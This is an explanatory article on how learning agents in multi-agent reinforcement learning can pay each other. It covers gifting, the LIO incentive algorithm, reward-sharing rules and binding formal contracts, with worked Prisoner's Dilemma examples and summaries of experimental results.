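# Learning to pay other agents: reward-giving and contracts in multi-agent reinforcement learning

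## Social dilemmas between learning agents, and why simple gifts rarely solve them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own reward, a number, after every action, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. When the agents' interests conflict, this training often leads to an outcome that is bad for all of them. One group of remedies leaves the agents self-interested but lets them pay each other to behave helpfully. Economists have long studied such side payments between people and firms. Giving learning agents a way to pay each other has turned out not to be enough to make side payments work.

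An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes. Policy gradient methods run the environment from start to finish (one episode), then shift the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises expected reward, and repeat this many thousands of times. The standard model for several agents is a Markov game, in which every agent picks an action at each step, the actions together determine what happens next, and each agent gets its own reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that, unlike a lone learner, each agent faces an environment that keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. An independent learner ignores this and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

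Extrinsic reward is what an agent gets from the environment, before any payment between agents. Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards.

### The dilemma in one matrix

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when they all do so. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives A's reward, then B's.

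| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. So A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. But their total welfare is −4 if both defect, compared with −2 if both cooperate.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this matrix is mutual defection. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows with a short calculation that learning agents reach it without any strategic reasoning. The slope of an agent's expected reward per round with respect to its probability of cooperating is −1, however often the other agent cooperates, so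 every exact policy gradient step makes cooperation less likely.

The same calculation shows how large a payment B needs to learn to cooperate. If A pays B only for cooperating, the slope becomes the payment minus 1, so any payment above 1 turns B's learning towards cooperation. B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, which gets −1 instead of −3 if it cooperates and 0 instead of −2 if it defects. A payment between 1 and 2 would therefore leave both better off than if B had defected, but it is hard to get a learning agent to offer one.

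The payment needed for cooperation also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every number in the matrix by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged, but the payment must then exceed 10. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that one fixed-payment scheme loses its guarantee of cooperation when rewards grow in this way. Anyone who sets up payments between agents therefore needs to know roughly how much the agents gain by defecting.

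### Two test games

In most settings of interest, cooperating means carrying out a course of action that the agent must first learn. Researchers therefore also use sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games whose policies can be sorted into cooperative and defecting ones. When these policies play each other many times, their average rewards have the structure of a dilemma.

Yang and colleagues designed a deceptively simple game called Escape Room. The agents start in a room with a lever and a door, and the door opens only if enough of them pull the lever. The smallest version has two agents, and one must pull the lever to open the door. An agent receives a reward of −1 for pulling the lever or for moving to the door while nobody is at the lever, and 0 for standing still. The agent that goes through the open door receives 10 and ends the episode, which lasts at most five steps.

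The best possible welfare is 9, but the agent at the lever then gets −1, less than if it had stood still. This makes Escape Room harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation benefits both sides without any transfer. Here the puller gains only if the agents take turns over many episodes or if the one at the door pays it more than 1. Independent learners do neither, and those that Yang and colleagues trained stayed at the start or rushed to the closed door. Newer learning algorithms have not changed this. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained independent agents on a slightly simplified version with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and the agents never learned to pull the lever.

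Cleanup is closer to a real public good. Agents move around a small map and earn 1 for each apple they eat. Waste collects in a river, slowing the growth of apples as it builds up and stopping it at a certain threshold. An agent can clear the waste with a cleaning beam, but it gets no reward for doing so, and the others can eat the apples while it works. In Yang and colleagues' version, each episode starts with waste above the threshold and no apples, so an agent has to clean before any can eat. Mohamed and colleagues put five independent PPO agents on a larger map, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and found that the agents rarely cleaned.

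### Gifting

The most direct way to let agents send reward to each other is to add an action for it. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this as gifting. Agents learn when to give through ordinary reinforcement learning, and they make no promises in advance. In the zero-sum form, the giver loses exactly what it gives. In two other forms, the giver loses none of its own reward because gifts come from a separate budget, which is either fixed at the start of the episode or topped up as the agent collects apples.

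Lupu and Precup tested all three in Harvest, where ten agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Agents can also tag a rival with a beam, which removes the rival for 25 steps. Without gifts, the agents stripped the orchard, and their performance slumped from roughly training episode 1,500 to 3,500 before recovering. Budgeted gifts did not change this. With zero-sum gifts, performance dipped only briefly and reached its best level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

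Lupu and Precup trace much of the effect to accidental gifts rather than generosity. Early in training, agents take many actions at random, so a zero-sum agent sometimes gives a gift by accident and loses reward if another agent is in range. Tagging the others out of range avoids this loss, which is probably why the agents learned to aim the tagging beam. Every group also eventually used tagging to reduce the number of pickers to what the orchard could sustain. The zero-sum agents did show some sign of real restraint, since with both beams switched off they harvested more sustainably than the rest for part of training. By the end, though, gifts had almost disappeared in every group.

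One reason is that the benefit of a gift comes too late for ordinary reinforcement learning to account for it. Yang and colleagues explain this using the two-player Escape Room. Suppose A can see that B has chosen the lever and can then send B a reward of 2. B has already chosen, so A will collect its 10 at the door whether or not it sends the reward. The gift makes B more likely to pull the lever in future, but only after many updates to B's policy, which generally span many episodes. Reinforcement learning optimises the reward within a single episode, so in A's training data the gift appears as a loss of 2 with no gain to offset it.

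Experiments mostly support this. Yang and colleagues let policy gradient agents pay each other in Escape Room, either a fixed amount or any amount up to 2. The agents sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely across 20 independent runs, so gifting was not a reliable solution. In Cleanup, similar agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples, when it would have been better for one to clean and the other to harvest.

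Better feedback would not be enough to rescue it, because an agent that understood the game perfectly would have no reason to give. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove this for one-shot games, in which everyone acts once and simultaneously. Each of N agents picks an ordinary action and a gift of zero or more, and its payoff is

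reward from the original game − own gift + (sum of the others' gifts) ÷ (N − 1).

If everyone else's choices are fixed, an agent that takes an action gets the same reward from the original game, and the same amount from others, whether or not it also gives a gift. The only difference is that it loses what it gives, so it always does better by giving nothing. Therefore no agent gives anything in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one in which each agent plays a single action for certain), and the equilibria are those of the original game with gifts of zero attached. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents still defect.

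The bargain at a price between 1 and 2 fails when A chooses its gift at the same moment as B chooses its action, because A cannot then make the gift depend on B cooperating. B receives the gift either way and still gains 1 by defecting. Letting A wait to see B's action does not help in a single encounter, because once B has cooperated, A does better to keep the reward, and B has no reason to expect A to pay.

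Wang and colleagues note that repeated encounters may create new equilibria, in which one agent's behaviour depends on having received a gift, but learners may not find them. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a game in which players start with five chips each and take turns either passing one to another player or throwing it away. Giving fell to zero as the agents learned. They could adapt when a scripted partner returned their gifts, but the paper concludes that reinforcement learning can sustain giving only where some institution supports it. It proposes contracts between the players as that institution.

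### What gifts do achieve

Gifting has worked better in coordination games, where the good outcome is already an equilibrium but agents may fail to reach it. In Stag Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. Foraging gives a reward of 1 whatever the other agent does. Hunting gives 2 if both hunt, but a lone hunter takes a loss. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to forage. Independent learners mostly end up foraging, because hunting is worthwhile only if the partner is very likely to hunt too.

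Wang and colleagues added a zero-sum gift of 10 and trained pairs of agents from 1,024 random starting points in each condition. In the table below, the second column follows from the payoffs, and the last two show their results.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more often than | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
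| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was most dangerous, but did slight harm where it was least dangerous, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. Even in the best case, nearly four in five runs ended in foraging. The gain was smaller in larger groups. With four agents, joint hunting rose only from 5.1% to 7.4% of runs.

In a mathematical model of the same game, Wang and colleagues found that gifting enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, which is the range of starting policies from which agents learn to hunt together. They attribute this to the gift offsetting the recipient's risk, but that cannot be the cause in their model. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift adds the same amount to both options and has no effect on the recipient's learning step. The larger basin must come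 from the reduction in the giver's reward, which changes how the giver's own policy moves early in training. That would fit the results in Harvest, where only gifts that reduced the giver's reward had much effect.

Gifting therefore gives designers a simple training aid when no agent would gain by leaving the good outcome once the agents reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains by leaving mutual cooperation, so temporary gifts during training cannot keep them there.

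### Two ways to make payments work

One option is to keep payments voluntary but train the payer to learn how its payments change what the other agent learns. Yang and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this, called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). The payer needs either direct access to the other agent's policy and updates or a model of them, which it can build only if it can observe or estimate what the other agent sees, does and earns. That information may be hard to get when the agents are programs from rival companies.

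The alternative is to commit to payments before play begins, through formal contracts that transfer reward according to what the agents do. A then can't keep the reward once B has cooperated, so B can count on being paid. The agents don't need access to each other's learning processes, but they do need a party or mechanism to enforce the contract. It must be able to observe whether the agents met the terms and transfer the reward even when the payer would rather keep it.

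## Training an agent to pay others: the LIO algorithm and its tests

A LIO agent decides what to pay by estimating how a payment changes the recipient's next learning step, and how that step then changes the LIO agent's own reward.

Yang and colleagues build each LIO agent from two neural networks, a policy and an incentive function. The incentive function takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' latest actions, and sets a payment for each of those agents. Payments range from zero to a fixed maximum, so agents can reward but not fine each other.

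### One round of training

Each round has four steps.

1. The agents play an episode, and their incentive functions attach payments to what the others do.
2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, counting both its extrinsic reward and the payments it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

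The last step uses the chain rule. Let η stand for the parameters of the giver's incentive function, θ′ⱼ for recipient j's policy parameters after the update, and J for the giver's extrinsic return in the second episode. Then

dJ/dη = Σⱼ (dθ′ⱼ/dη) × (dJ/dθ′ⱼ).

The first factor is the effect of the payments on the recipient's update. The giver can compute it because the payments are part of the reward in the recipient's policy gradient. The second factor is the effect of the recipient's new policy on the giver. It has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the recipient's policy with the giver's reward.

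The cost is the sum of all payments in the first episode, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. It affects only the incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy does not decide what to pay, so penalizing the policy for payments would teach it the wrong behavior. A harvester in Cleanup, for example, might learn to avoid apples because its payments tend to coincide with eating them.

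The reward that trains the giver's policy never falls when the giver pays, and if the cost weight is small, paying has little effect on the incentive function's training either. LIO agents can therefore create new reward instead of transferring what they have, as Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*.

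### An update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose B cooperates half the time, and A pays it 1.5 for cooperating and nothing for defecting. B's slope is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If B's step size is 0.1, its probability of cooperating rises from 0.50 to 0.55. B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, so A's expected extrinsic reward rises by 0.10 per round. A payment of 1.6 would have raised B's probability to 0.56 and A's expected extrinsic reward by 0.12. Each extra unit of payment therefore raises that reward by 0.2, which is twice B's step size.

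An extra unit also costs something, but only in the rounds in which B cooperates. The payment for cooperation grows only if

2 × B's step size > cost weight × B's probability of cooperating.

With a cost weight of 1, the example gives 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so A cuts its payment. Once the payment drops below 1, B learns to defect. The slower B learns, the less a payment seems to achieve, because LIO counts only the effect of a single update, although A would also benefit from B's shift towards cooperation in every later episode.

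Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Early in training, the cost pushed payments towards zero, and they stayed there if its weight was too large. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. Without any cost, agents may make large payments that achieve nothing useful.

Proposition 1, the paper's only convergence result, states that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof, in Appendix B, follows the calculation above but has no cost term. At every update, the payment for cooperation rises by a constant amount and the payment for defection falls by the same amount. The difference eventually exceeds 1, after which both agents learn to cooperate. The experiments on this game also set the cost weight to zero, with a maximum payment of 3. Neither the proof nor these experiments show that an agent would learn to pay others when the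 payments come out of its own reward.

Sun and colleagues studied that harder case by subtracting each payment from the giver's reward. They prove that, for two initially identical agents in this matrix, cooperation is guaranteed to last if B's step size is at least 0.5, and that the agents do not converge to full cooperation if it is smaller. This condition is the inequality above with a cost weight of 1 and a partner that always cooperates. Their discount factor of 0.99 makes the step 100 times the learning rate, so the threshold is a learning rate of 0.005. In their simulations, a rate of 0.004 produced cycles in which A and B cut their payments whenever cooperation became common and raised them again when it collapsed. At 0.005 cooperation held. Each agent paid 2.5 for cooperation that was worth only 2 to it, which it could afford only because it received the same amount back.

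A step size of 0.5 is very large. At that size, a payment of 2 raises the probability of cooperating by 50 percentage points in one update, whereas neural-network policies normally change far more slowly.

### How LIO differs from LOLA

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced this approach with an algorithm called LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its return against the other agent's current policy, whereas a LOLA agent uses the policy the other will have after one more learning step and accounts for its own influence on that step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned a version of tit-for-tat, mostly copying the other agent's previous move.

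A LOLA agent can influence others only through its moves in the game, so a single policy has to play well and teach. In LIO, the incentive function does the teaching. LOLA also predicts the other agent's update, whereas LIO measures the effect of the actual update in a new episode. Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO without this new episode. The giver earned less and gave out more reward than necessary, and the results varied more.

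Both methods depend on assumptions about how the other agent learns. LOLA treats the other agent as a naive learner that does no shaping of its own. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent learns as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. Later methods relax some of LOLA's limits. M-FOS, described in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), treats a whole series of training episodes as one long game, so it can account for effects beyond the next update. Advantage Alignment, described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), also works with more than two agents.

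A decentralised variant of LIO works without access to the other agents' policy parameters. After each episode, an agent fits models of the others' policies to their observed actions, simulates a learning step on those models, and adjusts its payments accordingly. This variant solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly.

Yang and colleagues argue that needing the other agent's observations and rewards is no extra burden, because an agent needs the same information to pay rationally. This seems too strong, since an agent that pays for a pulled lever has to see the lever but doesn't have to know everything the other agent sees and earns.

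### What the first experiments found

Yang and colleagues compared LIO with independent learners, and with versions of those learners and of LOLA that could give rewards as an action. They also compared it with joint training, in which one central learner controls all agents and maximises welfare.

| Game | Agents | Runs | LIO | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 20 | Near the best joint reward, −2 | LOLA does about as well |
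| Escape Room, one at the lever | 2 | 20 | Near the optimum, 9 | Independent learners get negative returns; gifting and LOLA succeed only in some runs |
| Escape Room, two at the lever | 3 | 20 | Near the optimum, 8 | Independent learners again fail |
| Cleanup | 2 | 5 | Close to joint training | Independent learners compete for apples |

In Escape Room, the agent that ended up at the lever had received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for its other actions. In Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. The designers made this slightly easier by giving the incentive function a signal showing which agents had just used the cleaning beam.

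When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate but defected itself. Their joint reward was close to −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation. The LIO agent had the usual reason to defect because nobody was paying it to cooperate. Two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation because each pays the other. A company that deploys LIO among ordinary learners should expect it to pay them to cooperate while defecting itself.

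The recipient can also end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In another version of Escape Room, only one agent could use the door, and the other could only pull the lever or stay put. Total reward came close to 9, but the lever-puller averaged slightly less than the 0 it would have got by staying put. Once it had learned to pull the lever, it explored too little to stop, even when payments no longer covered the penalty of 1.

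Chelărescu's (2021) master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows this more starkly. Chelărescu cut the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. One LIO agent learned to pull the lever and kept pulling it after the payments stopped. Chelărescu then gave agents an extra action that let them refuse payments. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up staying at the start. This was a difficult test, because only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would have left both agents better off.

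In Cleanup, the paying agent ended up worse off. Chelărescu's thesis reports a return of about −60 for the harvester after payments and +100 for the cleaner, compared with about 5 each for two independent learners. When the harvester tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. The thesis kept Yang and colleagues' Cleanup settings, including a cost weight of 0.0001, so training put little pressure on the harvester's incentive function to reduce payments.

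### Where LIO breaks down

A trained incentive function can stop distinguishing useful actions from failed attempts. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the Cleanup harvester against scripted partners. Up to about episode 35,000, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it paid for misses too. Its real partner had by then stopped missing, so nothing in the training data maintained the distinction. The Escape Room results suggest keeping all agents exploring enough that they continue to make mistakes, although an agent that explores sometimes abandons useful work.

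The designer also has to set the maximum payment by hand. Yang and colleagues chose 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 for the other games, so that payments could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating.

One conference reviewer's main concern about the paper by Yang and colleagues was scale. The largest experiment had only three agents, and the reviewer asked for tests with five, seven or ten. The published version adds a five-agent Escape Room, in which three agents pull the lever and LIO reaches the optimum of 17. Yang and colleagues also note that a giver's computation grows linearly with the number of agents, because the gradient has one term per recipient. If everyone pays everyone, however, the total computation grows with the square of the group size. Escape Room is also much simpler than Cleanup, for which the paper has no results with more than two agents. Another reviewer asked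 for a systematic study of the cost weight. Yang and colleagues describe the weight as sensitive and list values that worked, but the paper contains no such study.

Independent tests have been less favourable. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, varied the set-up in Cleanup and found LIO sensitive to random starting positions and to whether designers build prior knowledge into the incentive function. When they froze the learned incentive functions and made the agents explore afresh, LIO did not reliably produce incentives that kept the system stable. LIO's success may depend on givers continually adjusting to a particular partner, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to train a payment scheme once and then leave it in place.

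In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran LIO five times in each of four games, including a four-agent Cleanup, and it did poorly in all of them. They also found that LIO was hard to move between games because its payment scale had to be set by hand. These runs are weaker evidence against LIO than a dedicated replication would be, because they served as a baseline for a competing method and used a version of Cleanup in which agents had to walk to the waste instead of clearing it from a distance. Still, the results agree with the robustness study.

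### Fixed rules for sharing reward

The competing method, LASE, replaces learned incentives with a rule. Each agent gives away part of its reward, so the total reward stays the same. To decide how much agent B should get, agent A estimates its expected return given what B did and subtracts the average return it would expect across the actions B might have taken. A larger difference gives B a larger share, and B gets nothing if the difference is negative.

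In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents eventually cooperated about 93% of the time. In Cleanup, one of four agents did all the cleaning and the other three shared their rewards with it. Kong and colleagues measured equality on a scale where 1 means equal rewards. LASE scored 0.80 and joint training scored 0.50. When they placed a LASE agent among scripted partners, it gave more reward to one that always cleaned than to one that always harvested.

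Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that addresses changes in reward scale. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and the agents adjust their rewards by that difference. Suppose A has been steadily exploiting B, whose average reward is −3, and A defects again and gets 0. B replies with −3, which A adds to its reward and B subtracts from its own. This swaps their rewards, leaving A with −3 and B with 0.

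Cooperating is now better than defecting whatever the other agent does. It gives −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change this ordering, and nobody has to choose a new payment.

Altmann and colleagues tested this by making rewards grow steadily, grow in steps, decay or oscillate during training. They did 20 runs per condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent Harvest. LIO maintained cooperation in the four-agent coin game but lost much of it in the other games. DRIVE maintained cooperation except for short dips when the oscillation brought rewards close to zero, which briefly removed the dilemma.

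LASE and DRIVE are easier to run than LIO because agents don't have to learn whether paying is worthwhile. For the same reason, they don't explain why a self-interested agent would take part. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise agents unfairly. They argue that withholding reports brings no stable advantage, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that sends no report can avoid the swap and keep its payoff of 0.

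Other researchers have used a central payer. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, adapts LIO's method for a designer that pays all agents to raise welfare. *IQ-Flow*, by Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, introduces a central payer that learns from records of play and needs no access to the agents' policies or learning rules. It outperformed the earlier designer in Escape Room and two-player Cleanup. With a central payer, agents don't need to model each other, but someone has to supply the reward it hands out.

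## Setting up binding contracts: definition, theorem and training

A formal contract is a binding rule that transfers reward between agents according to what happens in the game. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, define one for Markov games. For each state s and each combination of actions a, the contract sets a transfer θᵢ(s, a) to every agent i, which is negative if the agent has to pay. While the contract is in force, agent i receives

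rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a),

where rᵢ is its extrinsic reward. The transfers to all agents sum to zero, so a contract can't create reward as LIO's payments can.

Contracting adds two stages before the game:

1. One agent proposes a contract from the contract space, which is the set of contracts that agents are allowed to propose.
2. Every agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If all accept, they play with the changed rewards. If any agent rejects, they play the original game.

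An agent can therefore refuse any contract that it expects to leave it worse off, but it can't withdraw after accepting.

### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A proposes that any agent that defects must pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. The rewards become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

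If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, and any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither pays the penalty.

Both agents now get −1 instead of −2, but A can do better by adding a signing fee of 1, which B pays to A whatever happens in the game. The fee lowers B's reward by the same amount in every cell, so B still does best by cooperating. A ends up with 0 and B with −2. B would have got −2 from mutual defection without the contract, so A takes the whole gain of 2. If B needs a positive reason to sign, A can lower the fee to 0.99.

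If B were the proposer, B would take the gain instead. A designer could pick the proposer at random before each game, which would give each agent −1 on average, but each contract would still be one-sided. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure a fair split. The other agents' payoffs depend on how they would do without a contract, so those who would do worst without one get the least.

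### Why the proposer aims for the highest welfare

The proposer's power to take the whole gain also makes contracts efficient. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone at any point in the game, including after an unexpected or rejected proposal.

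In outline, the proof starts from the joint behaviour that gives the highest welfare. The proposer can write a contract with penalties large enough that no agent wants to depart from this behaviour. It can then add a fee for each of the others that leaves them barely better off than if they had rejected the contract. They accept, and the proposer receives the highest possible welfare minus what the others would have got without a contract. The proposer can't influence what they would have got, so it earns most when welfare is highest. If an equilibrium had lower welfare, the proposer could gain by switching to a better contract, offering the others slightly more and keeping the rest, which contradicts its being an equilibrium.

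The theorem depends on three conditions. All agents must observe the full state and all actions. The contract space must contain the necessary penalties and fees. There must be a single proposer, because agents with competing proposals would each try to claim the gain.

A further condition concerns how the agents vote. If they vote simultaneously and each expects another to reject, no agent can change the outcome by accepting, because one rejection blocks the contract. If they all reject every proposal for this reason, the proposer can't gain by changing its offer, and the agents play the original game. Rejection by everyone is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leads to mutual defection.

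The proof in Appendix A rules out rejection by having the proposer improve its offer slightly. This works when a single agent's vote decides the outcome, but a better offer gives an agent no reason to accept if its vote makes no difference. The problem arises even with two agents, because the proposer votes too. CoopEval, a test of cooperation between language-model agents, reports an equilibrium of this kind in its own voting version of contracts.

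A designer can fix this problem by having agents vote one at a time, in public. If everyone else has already accepted, the last voter decides the outcome and accepts any contract that benefits it. The voter before it can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies back to the first voter. With two agents, it is enough to count the proposal as the proposer's vote. Learning agents may avoid the problem without such a change, because they vote partly at random early in training. Each vote is then sometimes decisive, so the agent can learn that accepting a good contract benefits it.

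### Choosing which contracts to allow

Christoffersen and colleagues pick one kind of behaviour to reward or penalise in each game and let the agents negotiate only the size of the transfer, so each contract is a single number. In Cleanup, the other agents pay an agent for clearing waste. In Harvest, an agent that picks an apple where few other apples remain nearby has to compensate the rest of the group. Without this restriction, a contract in Cleanup could set a different transfer for every arrangement of agents, apples and waste, and for every combination of actions, which is too large a space for any learner to search.

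These small spaces don't meet the theorem's condition that the space be rich. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, covers them. It shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the state, so the designer doesn't need to worry that an additional contract will give the agents bad incentives. The remaining trade-off is in learning, since a larger space may contain better contracts but agents need more experience to find them.

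The designer has to know a good deal about the game to choose a small contract space well. They have to recognise that clearing waste matters in Cleanup and that picking the last apples causes the damage in Harvest. The contract must also be able to detect these actions. LIO agents instead have to learn which actions to pay for, although Yang and colleagues gave them some help in Cleanup too.

### Learning to play before learning to sign

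Early in training, agents that learn to propose, vote and play all at once don't know how to take advantage of a contract. A Cleanup contract that pays generously for cleaning has no benefit if no agent has learned to clean, so the agents have no reason to accept it. If they reject it, they never get the practice that would have shown them its value.

Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this with a two-phase training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the training program imposes randomly drawn contracts, and the agents learn to play under each of them. In the second, the agents learn to propose contracts and vote on them. By then they can play well under any proposed contract, so their rewards realistically reflect what each contract is worth.

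The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many weightings of several goals. A contract similarly changes how an agent weighs its goals. An agent in Cleanup should mostly pursue apples when the contract pays little for cleaning, and give more weight to the river as the payment rises.

The method requires someone who can impose contracts during the first phase. A developer who trains all the agents in a simulator can do this easily. Companies that train their agents separately would have to agree to a shared practice period or each simulate the others' agents.

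Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. The games were Harvest, Cleanup, a traffic simulation and single-move games such as Public Goods, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The researchers compared MOCA with joint training, separate training (in which each agent learns for itself without contracts) and gifting.

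Agents with contracts generally achieved higher welfare than agents that were trained separately or could only give gifts, and came close to the welfare of joint training, with exceptions in Public Goods and two-agent Harvest. The comparison favours contracts in one respect, because the contract space already singles out the behaviour that matters, whereas agents that can only give gifts have to discover it. The results therefore show that self-interested learners can agree on a useful price and act on it, but not that they could work out for themselves what a contract should be about.

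### How much reward has to change hands

A simpler kind of contract does not need to specify any behaviour. Each agent commits in advance to keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest s for which cooperation is still each agent's best choice whatever the others do, and call it the game's self-interest level.

The calculation is short for the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. By cooperating, an agent lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. It bears a share s of the loss and receives a share 1 − s of the other's gain, so cooperation pays if

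2 × (1 − s) > s,

which means that s must be below two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the agent is indifferent. Each agent therefore has to hand over more than a third of its reward. Willis and colleagues use a version in which cooperation gives the other agent 3 instead of 2, and there agents can keep up to three quarters.

Unlike a fixed penalty, which becomes too small if rewards grow, the two-thirds limit stays the same at any scale.

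The required share also depends on which agents benefit from each other's cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two versions of the game with three agents. When each agent's cooperation benefits both of the others equally, agents can keep at most three fifths of their rewards. When it benefits only one of the others, they can keep three quarters, provided that each gives the remaining quarter to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. If they divided that quarter equally, half of it would go to an agent that has no influence on the giver's reward.

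Games that unfold over time have no such formula, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold by experiment. They first trained seven agents without sharing rewards until they settled into selfish behaviour. They then lowered the share of its own reward each agent kept, in preset steps down to an equal split among all seven, and trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. They ran this procedure five times in each game. They took the threshold to be the largest share at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

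| Game | Estimated share an agent can keep | Average total reward just above the threshold | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 29% to 33% | 295 | 540 |
| Cleanup | 25% to 29% | 4,173 | 4,613 |

If all seven agents shared everything equally, each would keep 14%. These games therefore require much more sharing than the Prisoner's Dilemma, though less than fully equal sharing. In Cleanup, one agent became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

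The thresholds are deliberately strict because they measure how much sharing it takes to make agents cooperate after they have already learned to be selfish. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their reward, but more slowly. A designer who introduces sharing from the start may need less of it.

The same experiments suggest why two-agent Harvest was an exception for MOCA. Without sharing, groups of two to four agents kept the orchard productive in all five runs, and it collapsed only in groups of five to seven. An agent in a small group suffers much of the harm from its own overpicking, so there is little for a contract to correct.

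### Payments that nobody has to accept

Formal contracts require everyone's consent. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that even a promise to pay another player can do harm when it is made without consent. In its model, the players simultaneously announce binding promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". The promises take effect without a vote, and the players then play the game.

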